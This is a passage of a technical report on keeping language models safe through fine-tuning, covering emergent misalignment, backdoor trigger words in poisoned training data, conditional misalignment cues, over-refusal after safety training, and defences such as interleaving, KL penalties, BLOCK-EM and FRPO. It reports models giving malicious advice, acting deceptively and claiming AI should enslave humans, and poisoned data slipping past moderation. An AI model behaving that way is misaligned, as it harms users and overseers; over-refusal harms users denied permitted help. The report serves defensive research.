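Training on refusals with specific explanations gave the safest model both before and after customisation, but part of its final advantage came from starting out safer. On Qwen, the rate of harmful replies rose by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals. After customisation, all nine models gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests, so better wording of refusals can't replace rehearsal during customisation.

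These findings are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues. Many of the refusals in their dataset also mention the request, for example by declining to help with theft and suggesting a legal alternative. A clear refusal that gives a specific reason fits both sets of findings.

### A procedure for a fine-tuning provider

These steps assume that the provider controls the training and the customer supplies the data.

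1. Test the original model on at least two sets of harmful requests, a set of harmless lookalikes and some ordinary prompts. Use the system prompt that the finished model will have.
2. Collect several hundred harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm, and have the original model answer them. Keep the refusals that address the specific request. Add harmless lookalikes with helpful answers, and set aside some of both kinds for testing.
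3. Start with safety examples equal to 1% to 2% of the customer's data, and at least 100 of them. If the ASR is still too high, increase the share towards 5% and watch over-refusal.
4. Train with a modest learning rate and a penalty on changes to the original model's outputs on the safety examples. Storing all the scores for 250 answers of 200 tokens would take about 3 gigabytes for Llama 2, but with LoRA the provider can recompute them with the adapter switched off. If the software supports only the ordinary loss, mixing in the refusals is a reasonable substitute.
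5. Repeat every test from the first step, check that the replies are still coherent, and look at each category of harm separately. Also test with the first few tokens of a harmful answer already supplied.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that adding a safety loss controls only average behaviour, and proposes limiting the rate of regressions instead. A provider can apply this idea by counting the requests that the original model refused but the customised one answers. Even if none of 330 independent requests gets a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

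Providers need further precautions against customers who intend harm. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful training examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but none of the ten examples that gave the model an obedient identity. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples containing three trigger words, along with 100 ordinary refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger words and 63.3% of those with them. A provider who accepts training data from strangers therefore also has to monitor the model's replies after release.

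## Stopping narrow harmful data from spreading misbehaviour

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave far outside that set, an effect Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained chat models to write code with security holes and not mention them. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans when given prompts unrelated to code. Fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's summary (2026) of the group's follow-up paper.

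This misbehaviour differs from the weakened refusals of the previous section, where the model complies with harmful requests. Here, the user asks something harmless, such as how to make a quick buck, and the model gives a harmful answer. A test made up of harmful requests can miss this entirely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore track refusals separately from other misbehaviour. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

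### Is it forgetting?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code wears away a model's alignment, so its older behaviour returns. He compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the chat version, and the chat version after training on insecure code. The original chat version gave a sample harmful answer a very low probability, while the other two gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other.

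Further training in itself explains almost none of the misalignment that appears after training on harmful advice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B on either correct or harmful legal, medical or security advice. The model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.3% of general questions after training on correct advice, compared with 20% to 26% after the same amount of harmful advice. For code, the rates were 1.3% and 4.0%, so further training in itself might account for about a third of the misalignment there.

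Simple erosion also doesn't easily explain another of Giordani's experiments. Betley and colleagues had built a control dataset with the same insecure code, but the requests said the code was for teaching, and models trained on it passed their tests. Giordani compared the gradients from the two datasets and found that they were often perpendicular or opposed, although the answers were identical. What the model learns evidently depends on what the request implies about the assistant's intent.

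The main rival explanation is that models learn general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour in one domain. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner trained models to give bad medical advice while answering other questions normally. To do this, they had to add a KL penalty that preserved behaviour in other domains. The generally misaligned models fitted the training data better, even after accounting for how much training had changed them, and were less affected by small disturbances. When Soligo and Turner removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became generally misaligned too.

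A toy model shows how giving bad advice on all questions can be easier to learn than giving it only on medical ones. Suppose a model has a general weight g and a medical weight n, both starting at 0. Its tendency to give bad advice is 2g + n on medical questions and 2g on all others, and it is trained only on medical questions, with a target of 1. Gradient descent raises g twice as fast as n and stops at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, which gives a tendency of 0.8 on other questions. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 1, fits the data equally well but is more than twice as far from the starting weights (1 against 0.45). Adding a penalty for changing the answers to other questions leads training to the narrow solution.

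*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports this account indirectly. It tested 29 learning schedules on one model and domain, and none improved broad alignment without raising training loss. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, offers a third explanation, closer to the gradient overlap of the first section. A network stores many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours, including harmful ones.

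These accounts are partly compatible. Pretraining may leave a representation of bad character that chat training suppresses and harmful data revives, because reviving it is the easiest way to reach a low loss. The accounts still differ on whether a repair would last. If the alignment had only worn away, restoring it once might be enough, but if general misalignment is the easier solution, it should return whenever harmful training continues without protection, as Soligo and Turner saw.

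### Five protections on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can't rely on spotting bad data. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models with rank-32 LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples. The four datasets contained insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Their general test used eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

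They compared five kinds of protection:

- A KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the harmful training data, with λ = 0.1.
- LDIFS, the activation penalty from the section on penalties, applied at every fifth layer with λ = 1.
- Persona-vector steering. The persona vector is the average difference between the model's activations under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one. Adding it during training supplies the bad character from outside, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction. Afterwards the developer takes it away.
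- Inoculation prompting, which does something similar in words. During training only, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless instructions and answers equal to 5% of the training data.

Each cell below gives the 7-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to held-out questions from the training domain. The second number should stay high. Although the harmful advice itself is unwanted, a high share shows that the model could still learn what the customer's data taught.

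| General / in domain (%) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
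| Interleaving, random | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Interleaving, selected | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Only interleaving both stopped most of the spread and left the narrow task intact on all four datasets. LDIFS had no measurable effect. The KL penalty reduced the spread, but it also cut in-domain learning by a third to nearly two thirds. On legal advice, no penalty strength both stopped the spread and preserved the narrow task. At λ = 0.03 the rate of general misbehaviour was still 18.4%, and at λ = 0.3 the model had learned almost none of the task. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found a similar trade-off between capability and alignment across seven methods.

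The choice of inputs for the penalty probably explains much of this. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful examples, where the task loss requires the model to change. Soligo and Turner computed theirs on other domains, and their models misbehaved in the narrow domain but not generally. The KL penalty's one clear advantage was coherence. After training on the legal data, 2.3% of general answers were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 15.0% with selected interleaving and 22.7% with no protection.

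The larger model was more vulnerable, with a general rate of 35% to 41% on the three advice datasets. The KL penalty brought this down to between 2.5% and 5.8%, and persona vectors to 1.2% or less, again with less in-domain learning. Inoculation left 4.5% to 6.3%, a much better result than on the small model. Selected interleaving left 4.0% on legal advice, 7.9% on medical and 5.7% on security, hardly better than the 3.2%, 11.3% and 5.3% left by random interleaving. With added data equal to 50% of the training set, selection brought all four rates below 0.5%.

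Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence. For example, the KL result for legal advice is 2.2% in the main comparison but 3.0% at the same setting in the sweep over penalty strengths. The difference between 25.3% and 2.2% is large enough to be reliable, but the ranking of the three best methods is much less reliable.

### How they selected the mixed-in examples

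The selected examples came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, an open collection of instructions and answers. Kaczér and colleagues first trained several misaligned models on purpose, never using the dataset that they were about to defend against. For each candidate answer they computed its average loss per token under the aligned model, L_aligned, and under the misaligned models, L_mis (itself an average over those models). The score was

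s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very short or easy answers from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 about 0.25. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one doesn't, so training on it pulls against the bad character.

Many of the top answers were refusals, and training on them made replies to ordinary questions less coherent. The final version therefore drops any answer whose first ten words include one such as "sorry" or "cannot". Scoring 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 customers' fine-tuning runs.

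A developer can also have the original model write the answers. With 5% added data, this protected the small model about as well as random examples did (2.5% against 2.3% on legal advice). The main comparison shows better figures for the small model with this method, but they match the runs with 20% added data. The method's main advantage was coherence in the large model, where 1.7% of general answers were incoherent after legal training, against 7.6% with random examples. This fits the earlier finding that a model's own answers are safer to rehearse than other people's.

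### Redefined arithmetic and Faroese

A provider would apply any protection to every customer, and most customers have harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested protections on three harmless tasks. In the first, OpSwap, the model simplifies expressions whose operators may have new meanings. If plus and times swap meanings, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes 8 + 2 − 2, which is 8 instead of the usual 10. In the second, the model answers questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learns GSM8K school mathematics by reinforcement learning.

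| Correct answers (%) | Usual operators | Plus and times swapped | Faroese | Mathematics (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No protection | 37.0 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Persona vector | 36.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
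| Interleaving, selected | 37.1 | 36.1 | 40.3 | not tested |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators or two harder sets of redefinitions, but it learned Faroese question answering slightly better than without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues leave the reason open. The most likely one is that the right answers in the operator tasks are further from what the original model would write. After "4 + 2 =", the original model gives nearly all its probability to 6 and almost none to 8, the right answer after the swap. In the Faroese task, the model only has to copy a phrase from the passage, which it already does in other languages. Its score of zero on this task before training may be due in large part to the exact-match scoring, which rejects a correct answer wrapped in a sentence.

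Their notation suggests a penalty of KL(q‖p), where q is the current model's probability and p is the original model's, which grows very large where p is tiny. At λ = 0.1, if the original model gives the right token a probability of 10%, the combined loss is lowest when the current model gives it more than 99.9%. If the original gives it one in a million, the combined loss is lowest at only about 69%, and an answer with several such tokens in a row will often go wrong. This alone doesn't explain a score of exactly zero. The penalty probably also slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data.

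Persona vectors, by contrast, failed in reinforcement learning, where accuracy fell well below the untrained model's. The vector distorts the model's own attempts, so there may be few correct ones to reinforce. When the model imitated fixed answers, the vectors did no harm, and across five repeated runs they raised the Faroese score from 40.7% to 48.9%.

### Why studies of interleaving disagree

Other studies have found that interleaving doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 to investigate why the results disagree. No single property of the mixed-in data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, because the standard questions are short and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues built their test from the standard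 questions, so their low rates may not carry over to longer prompts.

The same paper identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of harmless data will work. Rewriting harmless data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment at both sizes. If that holds up, a provider could check a set of examples before paying for a training run.

Response length has also misled researchers about realignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the apparent cure. With lengths equalised, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts of several harmful datasets without changing their content and found that format alone could largely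 determine how much misalignment followed. This may partly explain why insecure code did so much less damage than bad advice in Kaczér's runs.

A more serious objection is that interleaving may hide the misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

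The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes that were unsafe whenever the dish contained fish, and the rest were ordinary recipes. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked for ideas on a boring fishing trip, but none when asked about a boring road trip. Training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat after the insecure code didn't solve the problem either, since code-like prompts still brought out misaligned answers.

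Inoculation prompts had the same weakness, because the prompt used in training became a trigger for the misbehaviour. Harmless prompts of similar form also became triggers, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers reduced this effect but did not remove it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less transfer between prompts when inoculation is combined with interleaved self-reports. On GPT-4.1, the self-reports also worked better than ordinary harmless data.

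These results are consistent with the idea that training settles on the easiest solution. A character that was bad everywhere would fit the harmless data poorly, so the model learns one that is bad only when the prompt resembles the harmful examples. The resulting misbehaviour is narrower than ordinary emergent misalignment but still much broader than the task. A provider should therefore test a customised model on ordinary questions that match the customer's data in format, vocabulary and length.

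### BLOCK-EM

Penalties on outputs restrict every kind of change. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead restricts a few internal features that seem to drive the misbehaviour. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper uses layer 20 of 32 and a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

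1. They ran the original model and a deliberately misaligned copy on 44 prompts and shortlisted the features whose average activation had changed most.
2. They pushed the original model along each feature's direction to see whether it began to misbehave, and pushed the misaligned copy the other way to see whether it stopped.
3. They ranked the features that passed by how strongly they worked while answers stayed coherent, and kept 20.

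During fine-tuning, the penalty is

Σ_up max(0, z_k − z⁰_k)² + Σ_down max(0, z⁰_k − z_k)²

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here z_k is the activation of feature k in the current model and z⁰_k its activation in the original. The first sum covers features that rise in misaligned models and the second those that fall. Movement in the safe direction costs nothing.

After training on incorrect financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. The penalty lowered this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the twentieth worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. The features found with financial data also worked on other subjects. Across six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent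 answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model learned its narrow task only 4% less well. A KL penalty on the same tasks gave a worse trade-off.

Penalising 20 random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters. But the protection wore off, and at λ = 3,000 about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data, even though the penalised features stayed suppressed throughout. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it wrote each token, misalignment disappeared, so the signal was already present at that layer in a form other than the penalised features. They searched again and found more features at that layer that could steer the behaviour. Blocking those as well lowered the misalignment rate but didn't stop it from rising. This is roughly what the easier-solution account predicts, since training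 on the harmful data keeps favouring a general change by any means that isn't blocked.

### Why an activation penalty failed here

LDIFS had no effect on emergent misalignment, whereas the hidden-state penalty tested by Alssum and colleagues preserved most refusals. The most likely reason is that LDIFS was too weak. Kaczér and colleagues varied its weight λ from 0.01 to 1, but with the legal advice data, the general misalignment rate stayed between 25% and 27% and the in-domain rate barely changed. A strong enough penalty should at least have made the harmful advice harder to learn, as the KL penalty did. The penalty Alssum and colleagues tested was clearly strong enough, since on Mistral 7B it cut the attack success rate to 12.5%, but it also lowered the mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%.

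The choice of layers is a weaker explanation. BLOCK-EM was much less effective at the final layer than at layer 20, although the final-layer test used an autoencoder made for a slightly different model. If depth were decisive, LDIFS, which covered layers throughout the network, should have worked better than Alssum and colleagues' method, which penalised only the last layer.

Even with a stronger penalty, LDIFS would probably have been limited by the data. Both it and the hidden-state penalty compare activations on the customer's own examples. This interferes little with learning from harmless mathematics problems, but on harmful examples it conflicts with the task loss, as the KL penalty did. The hidden-state penalty already failed when 20% of the data was harmful, and at 30% the attack success rate reached 59.9%. In Kaczér's tests, nearly all the data was harmful, so a stronger LDIFS might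 have suppressed the general misbehaviour only by suppressing the narrow task too. To separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its data, a researcher could raise λ until the in-domain score starts to fall, then repeat the run with the penalty computed on general questions.

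## Safety training as the narrow task

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is narrow fine-tuning, and it can damage the model's other abilities. Researchers call this damage an alignment tax or, when the training is only about safety, a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from its level before safety training.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the broader tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the kind of answers that people prefer. In their version, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the model trained on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The model was training on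 its own fresh answers, so a tax can occur even with on-policy data.

Early stopping, weight penalties, LoRA and an output penalty all reduced the loss of pretrained abilities during RLHF, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these methods. It also beat rehearsal of pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when rehearsal used four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data.

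### What refusals cost a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One of their two datasets, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

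| Model (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the scores much less, but it also improved safety much less. Its effect on the scores is also less certain, because AIME has only 30 questions and the 10-point drop represents just three of them. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

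Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only 1 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it is close to a model's own style. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) by having the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of replies were safe, compared with 99.5% for the original data.

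Training on more data also lowered reasoning accuracy, which was 56.6% after 100 unrewritten examples and 16.4% after 600. A companion experiment with what appears to be the same 600-example setting gave 29.0%, so these figures are rough, but the drop is too large to be noise.

### LoRA for safety alignment

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but used LoRA to restrict the weight updates. They started from three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes over the data and LoRA for ten, and tested every checkpoint. The safety score was the share of 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that got a reply Llama Guard classified as safe. They tested reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming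 problems, with eight attempts per question.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate. With LoRA, the best 7-billion-parameter checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on AIME and programming but did slightly worse on GPQA. Their safety score was about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter LoRA model was as safe as the fully fine-tuned one but lost a little accuracy on every reasoning test.

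Very small adapters worked best. On the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning declined slightly between rank 1 and rank 8 and further at rank 64, where safety was also worse. Adapting only the feedforward layers worked as well as adapting attention too. Within those layers, it was enough to adapt the up projection, the matrix that expands the representation. Adapting only the matrix that shrinks it again gave a worse trade-off. A rank-1 adapter on the up projections of layers 17 to 32, out of 48, was about as good as one on all layers for AIME and GPQA and only slightly behind on programming. Adapters on early or late layers did noticeably worse.

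Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that full fine-tuning changed the model more than refusal required, and that the unnecessary changes interfered with reasoning. Earlier work had found that one or a few directions in a model's activations largely control whether it refuses, but full fine-tuning changed most weight matrices along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

They back this with a linear model in which the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions. Inputs for the new task contain a little noise along the old directions, and the old weights turn that noise into errors. Full fine-tuning, run to convergence, therefore deletes the old weights. A LoRA update of rank r has to spend its rank on the new task first, and only what is left over can delete anything. If the new task needs r_new directions, then, apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks,

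old loss ≤ C(r − r_new)/d_old

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and d_old measures how many directions the old task is spread over. One unneeded rank costs at most 0.8% of C when d_old is 118.5, 6% when it is 15.5 and 83% when it is 1.2. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore survive, provided it really is spread over many directions.

This theory probably overstates the damage full fine-tuning does in practice. If the noise is a tenth the size of the signal, gradient descent deletes the old weights a hundred times more slowly than it learns the new task, and a run of five passes would stop long before the old weights were gone.

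The learning rate is another possible explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Full fine-tuning may therefore have done worse partly because its rate was too high. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, and concluded in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that the learning rate and the training target mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

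A LoRA run can also preserve reasoning because the model learns little or nothing. When Xie and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on the original DirectRefusal data at a low learning rate, reasoning stayed at 58.0% and safety at 38.3%. Five of the eight individual scores were identical to their values before training, so either the adapter had almost no effect or the table contains copied figures. With the rewritten data and the same settings, the model reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, so the safety training did not lower its reasoning score.

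### Chat models, and questions the model refuses

The evidence on ordinary chat models conflicts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA gave no good trade-off for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and suggested that following instructions is spread over fewer directions than reasoning. Mou, Zhou and colleagues got good results on three larger chat models in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025). They trained the models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) paired with safe replies. One full fine-tuning run also included 12,000 general examples. Each cell shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, the MMLU score and the MATH-500 score, in that order.

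| ASR / MMLU / MATH-500 (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.1 / 70.4 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 54.5 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 / 67.2 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 9.3 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 6.3 / 0.4 |
| Full, with general data | 16.3 / 68.8 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 63.4 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 55.5 / 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 / 69.5 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 53.5 / 45.6 | 7.2 / 53.4 / 12.6 |

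LoRA on safety data alone kept nearly all the original performance and resisted these jailbreaks better than full fine-tuning with general data. The difference from the Qwen2 result could come from model size or from the tests, and neither study separates the two effects.

The MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3% are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a model that had merely lost its knowledge would score higher. Mou and colleagues read the replies and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same in programming tests, where their fully fine-tuned model often refused to write code but would do so if the test supplied the opening words of an answer. Much of the measured tax may therefore come from over-refusal rather than lost ability.

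Over-refusal harms users, but it has a different remedy from lost knowledge. After DirectRefusal training, Xie and colleagues' model answered only 49.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 100%. It answered 81.2% when trained on a dataset that includes harmless requests and contains reasoning about whether each request is harmful. When trained instead on ten harmful examples from that dataset, it answered 43.8%. A developer should count how many of the wrong answers are refusals before concluding that safety training has damaged reasoning.

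### Making safety robust in advance

Most protections in this report depend on whoever does the later fine-tuning. A company that releases a model's weights can't control that. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose making the safety training itself anticipate later changes. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model π that would still earn a high safety reward r after the worst change within a limited KL divergence:

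max over π of { min over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) }, with average KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ

Q is the model after some later fine-tuning, ρ limits how far it can move, and π_ref is the model before safety training. No search over possible fine-tunes is necessary, because the worst Q has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), which shifts probability towards the worst answers. The objective becomes

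−λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where a smaller λ prepares for larger changes, and a very large λ gives back the ordinary average reward.

Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.8 on every answer, and another earns 1 on 90% of answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the first part of the objective is still 0.8 for the first model but only about 0.45 for the second, because later training could easily make its bad answers more common. Training with FRPO therefore favors the consistent model. FRPO is a modified version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and takes no extra computation.

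Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models with FRPO and with ordinary GRPO, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned every model on Alpaca or GSM8K with no protection. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals on both datasets. Mistral's safety still fell sharply on GSM8K, though more slowly than with GRPO. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and LoRA or full fine-tuning, the Mistral model trained with FRPO remained safer than the one trained with GRPO.

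The clearest numbers come from a test that has nothing to do with safety. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, then on 25,000 programming examples.

| Score (%) | GRPO | FRPO, λ = 4 | FRPO, λ = 2 | FRPO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics before programming | 73.0 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics after programming | 42.3 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 53.6 |
| Programming after programming | 62.5 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 61.8 |

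With the best λ, the model retained 22 more points on mathematics than with GRPO at the same programming score. The gain was only 2 points at λ = 10, but it was at least 11 points at all six smaller values tested, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing λ precisely.

For large λ, the theory gives the rule λ ≈ s/√(2ρ), where s is the standard deviation of the reward. With s = 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, λ comes out between 0.09 and 0.35, a range that includes the value of 0.2 that worked best for safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ρ in the derivation limits the divergence over a whole answer, while the values of 0.02 to 0.3 are per token. The total for a 200-token answer would be 200 times larger.

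Safety training with FRPO only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Mistral's IFEval score fell from 39.6% to 36.6% with FRPO and to 34.4% with GRPO, and its GSM8K score fell by about 2 points with either method. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the FRPO and GRPO models scored within about a point of each other on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, so FRPO didn't protect safety by limiting how well the model learned the new task. When the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful.

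These tests used ordinary data, so they don't show whether FRPO would withstand deliberate training on harmful examples. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that larger changes ruin the model's helpfulness anyway, and in their runs helpfulness collapsed at a per-token divergence of about 0.3.

### Is safety that is easy to add also easy to remove?

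*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) calls LoRA a standard choice for safety training. If adding a rank-1 correction can make a model refuse, subtracting the same correction must undo it. It matters to developers whether ordinary customisation, which isn't aimed at refusals, tends to produce such a change.

A rank-1 adapter can produce refusals, and Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to raise the share of safe replies from 38% to between 88% and 98%. In separate experiments, Alssum and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals, even with LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite similar evidence and don't extend their result to customising a model that is already safe. They add that methods that restrict weight changes don't suit reasoning training, because learning to reason takes larger changes.

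Their theory may explain why the direction matters, although they don't draw this conclusion. In customisation, refusal is the old task. If refusal occupies a single direction, d_old is 1, and a lower bound in the same analysis implies that one unneeded rank is enough to erase it. This inference rests on a linear model trained to convergence, and nobody has shown that real customisation removes refusals this way.

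The ten-example result may also make safety look easier to add than it is. The s1.1 model came from a Qwen chat model that gave safe replies 82.8% of the time, and reasoning training had lowered this to 38.3%. The ten examples probably revived refusals the model had learned earlier. The plain pretrained Llama 2 that Pham and colleagues used needed several hundred examples.

Making the later fine-tuning low-rank does not guarantee safety either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that one dataset of covertly harmful code caused broad misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 models under low-rank training, but almost none under full fine-tuning.

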